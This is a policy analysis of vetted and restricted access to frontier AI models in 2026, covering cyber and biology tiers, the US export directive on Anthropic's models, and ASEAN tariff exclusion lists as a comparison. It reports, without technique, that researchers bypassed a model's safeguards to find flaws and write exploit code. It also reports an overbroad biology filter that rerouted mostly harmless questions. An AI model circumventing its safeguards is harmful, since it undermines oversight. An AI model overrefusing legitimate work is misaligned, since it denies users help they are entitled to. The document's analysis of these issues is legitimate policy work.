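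This may be enough for most defenders, and OpenAI said in May that the middle level handled "the vast majority" of legitimate defensive work. But some security researchers complained to TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

If the top tier is a place to observe the newest models, it should always contain something, so refilling it is not a fault in itself. The concern is how long each model stays there. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that downloadable models trail the best ones by about eight months, which suggests a rough deadline for Astra. Attackers might have something similar around May 2027, and if Blue members still had only the public safeguards by then, the restriction would mainly hold back defenders.

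## Vetted access to biological capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict help with biology, because someone could use it to make a weapon. The argument for giving defenders a head start is weaker here than in cybersecurity. A software maker that learns of a flaw can send every user a patch, so a few months' lead can remove some of the danger permanently. Defenders in biology work on vaccines, diagnostic tests and early-warning systems, which take longer to build, seldom close off a whole type of attack, and can't undo the deaths if an attack succeeds.

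OpenAI still wants defenders to have an advantage. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for government and allied partners working on outbreak planning, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. Giving defenders an advantage is a reason to admit these teams early, but it offers little help in deciding when to admit everyone else, because biology has no equivalent of the day when most users have installed a security patch.

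### GPT-Rosalind

These partners use GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for drug discovery and other life-science research. OpenAI launched it on 16 April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the first organisations to work with it.

The June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, depended heavily on vetting customers. OpenAI trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions that the public model would refuse, although it was still supposed to refuse malicious requests that would help someone build a weapon. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company also left out the automated monitors that block risky answers in real time on its public models. Instead, it looked for signs of misuse and could narrow or revoke a customer's access.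 These measures may stop a customer from continuing, but they cannot take back an answer already given.

To be admitted, an organisation needs a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use for the model, sound governance and the ability to control who uses it. Private applicants also go through business verification and compliance screening, while government bodies have a separate route for approved biosecurity and public-health work. Because OpenAI publishes these criteria, this is sensitive rather than restricted access, but OpenAI still has to judge whether an applicant meets each one. A scientist without an approved organisation or laboratory cannot apply.

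By November OpenAI had divided its customers into two tiers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Its members get the 5.5 model with extra safeguards and stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for what OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* calls "frontier biological work", and only its members can get the newest model. Discovery members need another review to move to Research.

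That newest model, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, which is on general sale. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that OpenAI did no further training to make it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. When OpenAI took each model's most common answer from 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals, Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. OpenAI changed only the limits on what the model answers and who may use it, whereas in cybersecurity it had created most of the difference between its tiers by retraining the model. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had refused only 1.8% of the questions, so vetted scientists now have a more capable model that refuses more questions of this kind.

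OpenAI launched the programme in the United States "to start", then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. In October it offered approved academic laboratories up to 30 free seats for up to 12 months, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), though only laboratories at US universities can apply.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept a second promise. In September it said that all eligible organisations would "continue to get access to the latest Rosalind models as they're released". Seven weeks later it released GPT-Rosalind-6 to "a limited set of approved Research organizations", and Discovery members stayed on the older model. OpenAI could argue that only Research members were eligible for the new model, but the promise commits it to very little if it can redefine eligibility at each release.

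### Exemptions from the biological filters

Scientists who want OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer blocks apply to a different scheme, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which is open to organisations whose proposed research fits their institutional mission. The terms require internal controls against misuse by staff, such as regular reviews of who has access, and a named person to oversee use. Customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and a customer that breaks the rules must cover third parties' claims. OpenAI may suspend access "in its sole discretion". A pharmaceutical company with a legal department can take on these duties more easily than a small laboratory.

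When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began with a much broader filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers objected as soon as they learned that the model rerouted questions about biological and chemical research. The filter also affected people who weren't doing research, such as patients trying to understand a laboratory result.

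Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) replies that the company knew the filter would frustrate legitimate users, but that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and the alternative was to withhold the whole model from users in every field for weeks or months. It adds that harmful and beneficial work can be hard to tell apart, since anyone who makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* defends that company's filters in a similar way, acknowledging "high friction" for some researchers and describing its approach as conservative.

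In August Anthropic rewrote the rules its filter learns from and retrained the filter, which cut the number of rerouted biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. By Anthropic's own standard, then, most of the rerouted questions had been harmless, which largely supports the complaint about everyday questions. The change did not resolve the complaint from professional researchers. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so scientists could not use Fable 5 for drug development.

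Anthropic committed to closing this gap by vetting researchers. In late August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists were "for now" still limited to its Opus-class models, while the company worked with the US government on a programme to give them Mythos-class ones. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* described this Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only in early September. Anthropic has since announced that it gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, but it is unclear how many scientists have received access. Grant applicants whose projects are likely to run into the biology filters might also be eligible for an individual exemption, according to Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*.

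Vetting gives the developers power over an industry that Anthropic is entering. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reported that Anthropic had bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock and planned preclinical drug work in areas that traditional companies find unprofitable. A biotechnology firm working on the same disease as Anthropic could have to ask a competitor for access. *Asymmetry by Design* suggested letting a third party run admissions in such cases, which seems at least as useful here as in cybersecurity.

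### The trial with laboratory novices

Whether the filters are justified despite this drawback depends partly on how much a model helps someone who could not otherwise do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and the others with only the internet. The primary measure was completion of the whole workflow, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved. The difference amounts to about one person and could easily be due to chance.

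The researchers also pooled the results across tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

The trial is good evidence that a high score on written tests does not translate directly into practical help. By 2025 the best models outperformed experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, yet very few of the novices who used such models finished. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect.

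It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's content filters switched off. The model beat every model the group had tested before on three of its measures, according to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The gap between test scores and laboratory work may have persisted or narrowed as models improved. No comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model appears to exist.

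The trial also did not involve trained scientists, who can judge a model's advice and already have the practical skills that beginners lack. It is therefore more relevant to the filters on everyday questions than to vetting advanced researchers. Anthropic worries about trained scientists too. It cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes, and it says its own tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help. In September it also claimed to have found cases in which its systems could have been used towards biological weapons, a claim that met with some scepticism.

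### Restricting tools and data

OpenAI and Anthropic can vet only the users of their own models. Biologists also use smaller, specialised AI tools, for instance to predict the shape of a protein or design a new one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, proposed a way to control these tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). A developer would assess how dangerous its tool could be and check users more strictly as the risk rose. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, describes four levels of risk, with checks that depend on both the risk level and the kind of access.

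Users would qualify by showing that they are legitimate. NTI wants the criteria to be transparent, defensible and consistently applied, and the decision would rest mainly with whoever runs the tool. NTI recommends hosted interfaces with built-in oversight, and wants to require checks for the most powerful models rather than for every biological tool.

The framework is still far from a working access list. In February, a month after it was published, Yassif of NTI wrote that the organisation had not yet clearly defined the risk tiers or built a platform to demonstrate the idea. NTI's recommendations cover how users gain access, but set no date or event for moving a tool to a less restricted level. A tool would presumably move only if its developer reassessed the risk. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans a similar scheme for its own data and tools, so the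 approach may get a practical test.

General models are also making it harder to say what counts as a biological tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that its models designed new proteins using only reasoning and code, and roughly matched or outperformed specialised models on most tasks. They remained weak at predicting complete protein structures. If access rules covered only specialised tools, a user turned away from one might get similar help from a general model.

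Another proposal would restrict the data that developers need to train a dangerous model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type could contribute to dangerous capabilities, and controls would become stricter at each higher level. More than 100 researchers have endorsed governing some biological data the way institutions already govern sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). All but a narrow band of data would stay open.

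If the comparison with health records holds, researchers would qualify by showing a legitimate need, and the body responsible for the data would decide. The proposal ties a dataset's level to what a model could learn from it, so the level would not fall simply because time had passed. New evidence might lower it, for instance if models trained on similar data gained little from that data. Controls would have to begin before the data is published, as with model weights.

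The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent risky predictions without losing related beneficial ones. A model that can predict what makes a virus more virulent draws on much the same knowledge as one that checks whether a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. On this view, the main option is to exclude large amounts of data. The five levels avoid part of the problem because they classify whole types of data, but any type broad enough to matter will also contain data that vaccine researchers need. Vetted access would make the restrictions less of an obstacle for researchers who qualify.

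### Indefinite restrictions

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-Rosalind, its system card for version 5.5 and its current admission rules mention no route to general access. In cybersecurity this omission would undercut the head-start argument, but in biology it may accurately reflect that no such route is expected. If a developer expects a capability to remain too dangerous for the public, saying so is more honest than announcing a temporary limit and renewing it with every model.

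Candour also helps laboratories plan. A laboratory that knows the public model will not help with toxicology can apply for vetting or build its own tool instead of waiting for the next release. Anthropic's statements in August were less clear. The company promised researchers only vetted access, but by saying that Fable "isn't yet usable" for professional biology, it may have led some of them to expect that the public model would eventually help.

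Nobody has to justify an openly indefinite restriction again. ASEAN governments accepted this disadvantage for products on the General Exception List. An expiry rule would make someone justify renewing the restriction. But if renewal is automatic, nobody has to, and the restriction also misleads people because it looks temporary.

A developer could avoid both problems by calling the restriction indefinite and publishing a review of it every year. The review would need to cover how many legitimate requests the filters blocked, what freely downloadable models can already do, and how many applicants the company turned away. It would also need to weigh the restriction's drawbacks against the danger. Repeating the novice trial with current models would help most, since the best laboratory evidence on that danger comes from models more than a year old.

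## The US government's access limits of June and July 2026

In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use certain frontier models, which OpenAI and Anthropic had largely decided themselves until then. It barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone in response. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers, and about 20 got access. Both restrictions had ended by 9 July, but the government never published criteria for ending either one. The government's review process, which was meant to replace such improvised decisions, was still secret in September.

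### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations. The order gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends government networks, would decide using a classified test. The developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and they would together choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

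In the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order therefore limits how long the government can have a model to itself, but not how long the partners can have it before the public. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says that earlier drafts had reportedly allowed the government 90 days, and that the order has no criteria for choosing partners. The order also doesn't explain how a model stops being covered. If the threshold stayed fixed, more models would cross it each year, including some that were no longer unusual.

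Other parts of the order dealt with problems Glasswing had exposed. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to coordinate searching for software flaws and distributing patches. The Department of Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is close to the government role Ee and Kraprayoon had wanted.

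The order states that it is not meant to create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under older export laws that this statement did not affect.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less filtered Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it gave either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it but did not explain why it was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's reporting. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not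 Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic also withdrew the models from Americans, whom Lutnick had not barred, because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a minor flaw should not force the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

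The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Accounts of what happened next differ. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reports that relied on unnamed officials, says officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and then urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information and made no commitment. In its own statement, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have pressed Anthropic to act without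 showing it their analysis.

### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions that Lutnick's letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. If there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia, the department's export regulations also let it send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence. Such a letter can bind one company without a rule for the whole industry.

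Applying these provisions to Fable involved two novel claims. The first was that an AI model is itself a controlled technology, although a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered only model weights. The second was that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. Fable's users receive answers from Anthropic's servers but never the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

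Legal opinion was divided. Before the letter became public, Lawfare considered the likely legal framework "facially plausible". According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it was unsettled whether a company that answers a foreigner's prompt has exported anything. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported attack capabilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they knew of no earlier licence requirement on that ground that covered every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, so the courts may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

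On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind the requirement, how long the decision would take, and who in the administration would make it (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before controlling an emerging technology.

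Anthropic could ask for individual licences, but only Commerce could grant them or withdraw the requirement, unless a court intervened. The company could have restored access for Americans without permission if it had been able to verify nationality.

### The security case and the experts' objection

Lutnick was concerned that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, later compared the most capable AI models to nuclear weapons. In these statements,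 none of the three officials identified anything a foreign agency could do with Fable 5 but not with other available models.

Anthropic's own descriptions of its models support a better argument for the restriction. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, only safeguards keep the public from abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous for general use. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official who learned of a small bypass within days of the launch might reasonably have feared that larger ones would follow.

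The main objection was that Amazon's bypass revealed no capability that other models lacked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not also pose. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the directive. More than 80 security executives and experts had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

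Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its tests, but Stamos's review supports the results, and the government published no evidence against them. The objection is convincing about the bypass itself. It does not resolve the concern that someone could find a worse one, but that concern applies to every model whose safety depends on filters. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

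The bypass also cannot explain the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately left many safeguards off that model, so a way around Fable's filters showed nothing new about what Mythos could do. Any separate case for restricting Mythos would have to concern who was using it.

### The return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government eased its limits on Mythos 5 first, even though that model had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the model's licence requirement. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. In his letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The letter left the restrictions on Fable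 unchanged (Fortune, 2026).

This order makes sense if the government mainly feared that the models would reach foreign intelligence services, because it could check a short list of Mythos users but not the whole public. It makes less sense as a response to the bypass, which affected only Fable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Lutnick attributed the decision to his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Commerce could reimpose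 the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier raised more false alarms during ordinary programming, so Fable was slightly more restricted when users got it back. The company reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the researchers already thought so highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to know how much the new classifier contributed to the decision.

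These commitments resemble exit conditions, but the public learned of them only when the restriction ended. On 12 June, nobody outside the negotiations could have known that a new filter and a promise to cooperate would be enough to lift it.

Anthropic proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, to make future decisions more predictable, and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the tests, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability, because weaker models could do the same work without a bypass. A government could adopt such a scale, set a score above which it would intervene, and lift a restriction once a fix brought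 the score back down. The proposal covers only how companies should respond and does not bind the Commerce Department.

### GPT-5.6 and the promise of "coming weeks"

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The series had three models: Sol, the strongest; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said the partners' participation had been "shared with the government", whereas the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times said the Trump administration had approved them. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 partners. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, citing Bloomberg, reported that they used the models through Amazon's cloud service.

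The preview covered more than the most worrying capabilities. OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on two browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still thought a phased release was justified because Sol had improved on earlier models and it was uncertain how people might combine Sol with other tools. That reasoning is harder to apply to Terra, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public.

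OpenAI promised to make all three models generally available "in the coming weeks". Quartz (2026) reported that it began rolling out Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI thus kept its promise for its main model 13 days after the preview began. The public version still had safeguards against harmful cyber requests.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI was under a legal order to wait. But going ahead alone would have been a considerable risk, because Commerce had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken to Lutnick about the release on 24 June. OpenAI could promise to widen access soon, but keeping that promise depended partly on government officials.

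| Restriction | Dates in 2026 | Exit condition stated at the start | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals barred from Fable 5 | 12 to 30 June | None | Commerce Department, or a court |
| Foreign nationals barred from Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June, with exemptions from 26 June | None | Commerce Department, or a court |
| GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 customers | 26 June to 9 July | "Coming weeks" | OpenAI formally, with the administration's approval in practice |

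In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, developers and defenders, including those abroad. OpenAI was giving its opinion and could not decide the matter alone. It also said it was helping the administration develop a "repeatable process for future model releases", which could make government involvement routine.

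The government kept a role in the most restricted tiers, such as Anthropic's Specialized Access. This role is narrower than the one OpenAI objected to in June, in which the government helped decide which ordinary customers could use a general-purpose model.

### Foreign governments' access

The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of being offered it. Anthropic had made the offer in early June, after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The exemptions of 26 June did not restore the EU's access, because they covered only American organisations. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore access for its wider group of partners, including foreign ones.

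Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that this volatility is itself a security problem. Banks and software networks cross borders, so cutting off allied defenders and foreign AI safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the directive made no exception for allied governments. A similar restriction later could stop British testers from finding the next bypass.

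According to the same commentary, tight controls are unlikely to prevent such capabilities from spreading, and restricting a finished model does not slow the development of stronger ones. A short restriction could still delay a foreign intelligence service while defenders made repairs, but this one also took the models away from most of the defenders, so it was poorly suited to giving them a head start.

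*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from RUSI, another British institute, focuses on how the US government makes these decisions. It argues that treating access as a national security matter moves the decision from ordinary politics to a small group using criteria that outsiders cannot see. It does not object to governments examining models as such. The EU's AI Act also lets officials demand information and evaluate general-purpose models, but under published legal powers. The American order relies on a classified threshold and gives one government access to the model before anyone else.

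On this view, allies that can lose a model overnight will try to build their own or rely on downloadable ones, many of them Chinese. RUSI lists plans for a European technology package and a British "sovereign" model as signs of this. The evidence for a direct link is thin, because these projects also have industrial and political motives. But European lawmakers did call Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. The quick end to the controls is only partly reassuring to them, since Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. A foreign hospital or power company that built its defences around Mythos would need a substitute ready in case he did.

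RUSI also worries that, without common standards, each company has to negotiate with Washington alone, and that one already in dispute with the government is in a weak position to refuse. Anthropic was in that position in June, because it was suing over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a national security risk. A company may also gain commercially from being close to the government, which gives it some reason to accept a process it dislikes.

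### The review framework

The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration announced it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. Three AI companies had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the "current draft", so officials may still have been open to changes after declaring the framework finished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had finalised the framework but not published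 it.

The threshold for a covered model is also secret. A reasonable argument for this secrecy is that a published test could show foreign governments which attack skills American officials worry about most, and could let developers train their models to score just below the limit. The argument does not apply to the criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the government could tell a bank or water company what security it needs to qualify without revealing how the NSA tests a model.

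Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that both the partners and the criteria were still undisclosed in August. One of its sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Smaller and open-source developers worried that the rules would entrench the largest firms. The Aspen Digital essay had warned of a similar advantage when a developer chooses its early users in private. Here the large developers could also influence rules that their smaller competitors did not know.

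It is unclear whether later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, went through the review. A limited first release would not show that a model had been reviewed, because companies also restrict models for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before the order existed. A developer could release a model to everyone at once because the NSA had decided it was not covered, or because the developer had never asked. Outsiders could tell these cases apart if the government published the names of the models it reviewed and each review's start and end dates. Publishing this information would not reveal the classified test.

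## ASEAN's exclusion lists: the rules and the record

The American review's threshold, partners and timing were secret. Southeast Asian governments were more transparent about their trade restrictions in the 1990s. They listed the products whose markets they were not ready to open to their neighbours' exporters, and later set dates for opening most of them.

The exclusion lists were part of a trade agreement that six members of ASEAN (Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand) signed in January 1992. Each promised to lower its tariffs on goods from the other five to between 0% and 5% over 15 years, from 1993 to 2008. Under this arrangement, called the Common Effective Preferential Tariff scheme, a product qualified for the lower tariffs if at least 40% of its content came from ASEAN members.

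### The four lists

ASEAN's *Agreement on the Common Effective Preferential Tariff Scheme* automatically included every manufactured product and every processed farm product. A government that wanted to exclude something had to list it at the most detailed level of its customs codes, which was eight or nine digits. In these codes, 1006 is rice, 1006.30 is milled rice, and Malaysia's 1006.30.100 is glutinous milled rice. Governments chose what to include by six-digit group, but to protect a whole industry they had to list its products one by one.

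The table gives the rules for the six original members after they revised the timetable in 1994. Countries that joined later had later dates.

| List | What put a product on it | Tariff treatment | When it had to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion List, fast track | It belonged to a sector chosen for early cuts, such as textiles, chemicals or cement | 0–5% by 1998 if the tariff was 20% or less in 1993, otherwise by 2000 | Not applicable |
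| Inclusion List, normal track | It was in the scheme but not on the fast track | 0–5% by 2000 if the tariff was 20% or less in 1993; otherwise 20% by 1998 and 0–5% by 2003 | Not applicable |
| Temporary Exclusion List | The government was "temporarily not ready" to include it | No cut, and no lower tariff abroad for the country's own exports of it | By 1 January 2000, in five yearly instalments |
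| Sensitive List | It was an unprocessed farm product that the government wanted to open slowly | No cut at first, then cuts in steps to 0–5% | Entry by 2003, final rate by 2010 |
| General Exception List | The government thought its exclusion necessary for security, public morals, health or cultural heritage | No cut | No date |

Each government decided for itself what was necessary under the last heading. But the permitted grounds were narrow and did not include protecting a local industry from competition. A government that wanted to protect an industry had to use one of the lists with a deadline.

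### The decision to empty the temporary list

The Temporary Exclusion List had no deadline at first. The 1992 agreement provided only for a review in the eighth year, at which governments would settle the "final Exclusion List". Governments could therefore have moved a product from temporary to permanent exclusion without breaking any promise.

At a meeting in Chiang Mai, Thailand, in September 1994, ASEAN's economic ministers decided to complete the free trade area by 1 January 2003 instead of 2008 (ASEAN, 1994). Members would also move everything on the Temporary Exclusion List to the Inclusion List in "five equal annual instalments of 20%", the first by 1 January 1996 and the last by 1 January 2000. The ministers said a fixed period would give more certainty than a review after eight years. They also decided to include unprocessed farm products, which the 1992 agreement had left out.

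In December 1995 the governments wrote the new end date into the treaty. ASEAN's *1995 Protocol to Amend the Common Effective Preferential Tariff Scheme* (1995) requires that temporarily excluded products be "gradually included" by 1 January 2000. It doesn't mention equal instalments, so the schedule of one fifth a year rested on the ministers' decision, not the treaty.

### Checking the first instalment

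Because governments counted their exclusions in tariff lines, an outsider can check whether the first instalment was large enough. According to ASEAN's *New Time Frame*, the Inclusion List of September 1995 had 38,388 lines, or 89.03% of all tariff lines in the six countries, which implies a total of about 43,120. The Temporary Exclusion List had another 7.11%, or about 3,070 lines, so the rule required about 610 a year over five years. The first instalment contained 682 lines, about 11% more than required.

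ASEAN's *CEPT Product Profile* gives a higher figure for the temporary list, 3,322 lines in December 1993. If there were about as many general exceptions in 1993 as in 1995, the six countries then had about 46,300 lines altogether, including unprocessed farm products, and the temporary list made up about 7.2% of them, almost the same share as in 1995. The total fell by some 3,000 lines by 1995, perhaps because governments merged or redrew customs codes, and the temporary list shrank in proportion. One fifth of 3,322 is 664, so the first instalment was big enough on either count.

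Each year's instalment had to contain the same number of tariff lines, but governments could put off their most protected industries, so the instalments were not equally difficult. The first included chemicals and plastics. Motor vehicles were the largest category on the temporary lists of Malaysia and Thailand, and Malaysia's cars were the last products from the six original members to leave the lists.

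Indonesia found another way to gain time. In December 1995 it asked to take 15 tariff lines off its temporary list for processed products. The AFTA Council, the committee of ministers that supervised the free trade area, moved them to a new category for farm goods that state trading companies handled. ASEAN's *Joint Press Statement The Eighth AFTA Council Meeting* (1995) shows that the council insisted existing commitments should stand, but agreed to wait until 2003 to decide when these products would enter the scheme. There were few such lines, but anyone counting only the lines that left the temporary list would have mistaken them for products that had opened.

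### A slower timetable for farm products

Unprocessed farm products made up about 4% of all tariff lines in 1993, and fish, vegetables and fruit were the largest groups. ASEAN governments agreed to treat some of them like other goods and to put the most protected ones on the Sensitive List. The *Protocol on the Special Arrangement for Sensitive and Highly Sensitive Products* set the timetable for that list in September 1999.

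The six original members had to start bringing sensitive products into the scheme between 2001 and 2003 and finish by 1 January 2010. Vietnam had until 2013 (2010 for sugar), Laos and Myanmar until 2015, and Cambodia until 2017. By these deadlines, all of them had to cut tariffs on these products to 0–5% and abolish import quotas on them. For rice, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines obtained looser terms under a separate "highly sensitive" category.

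In the years in between, a government also could not apply the same rate for more than three years in a row, so it could not freeze the rate until the final year. Each cut had to be at least 10 percentage points, which ruled out token cuts.

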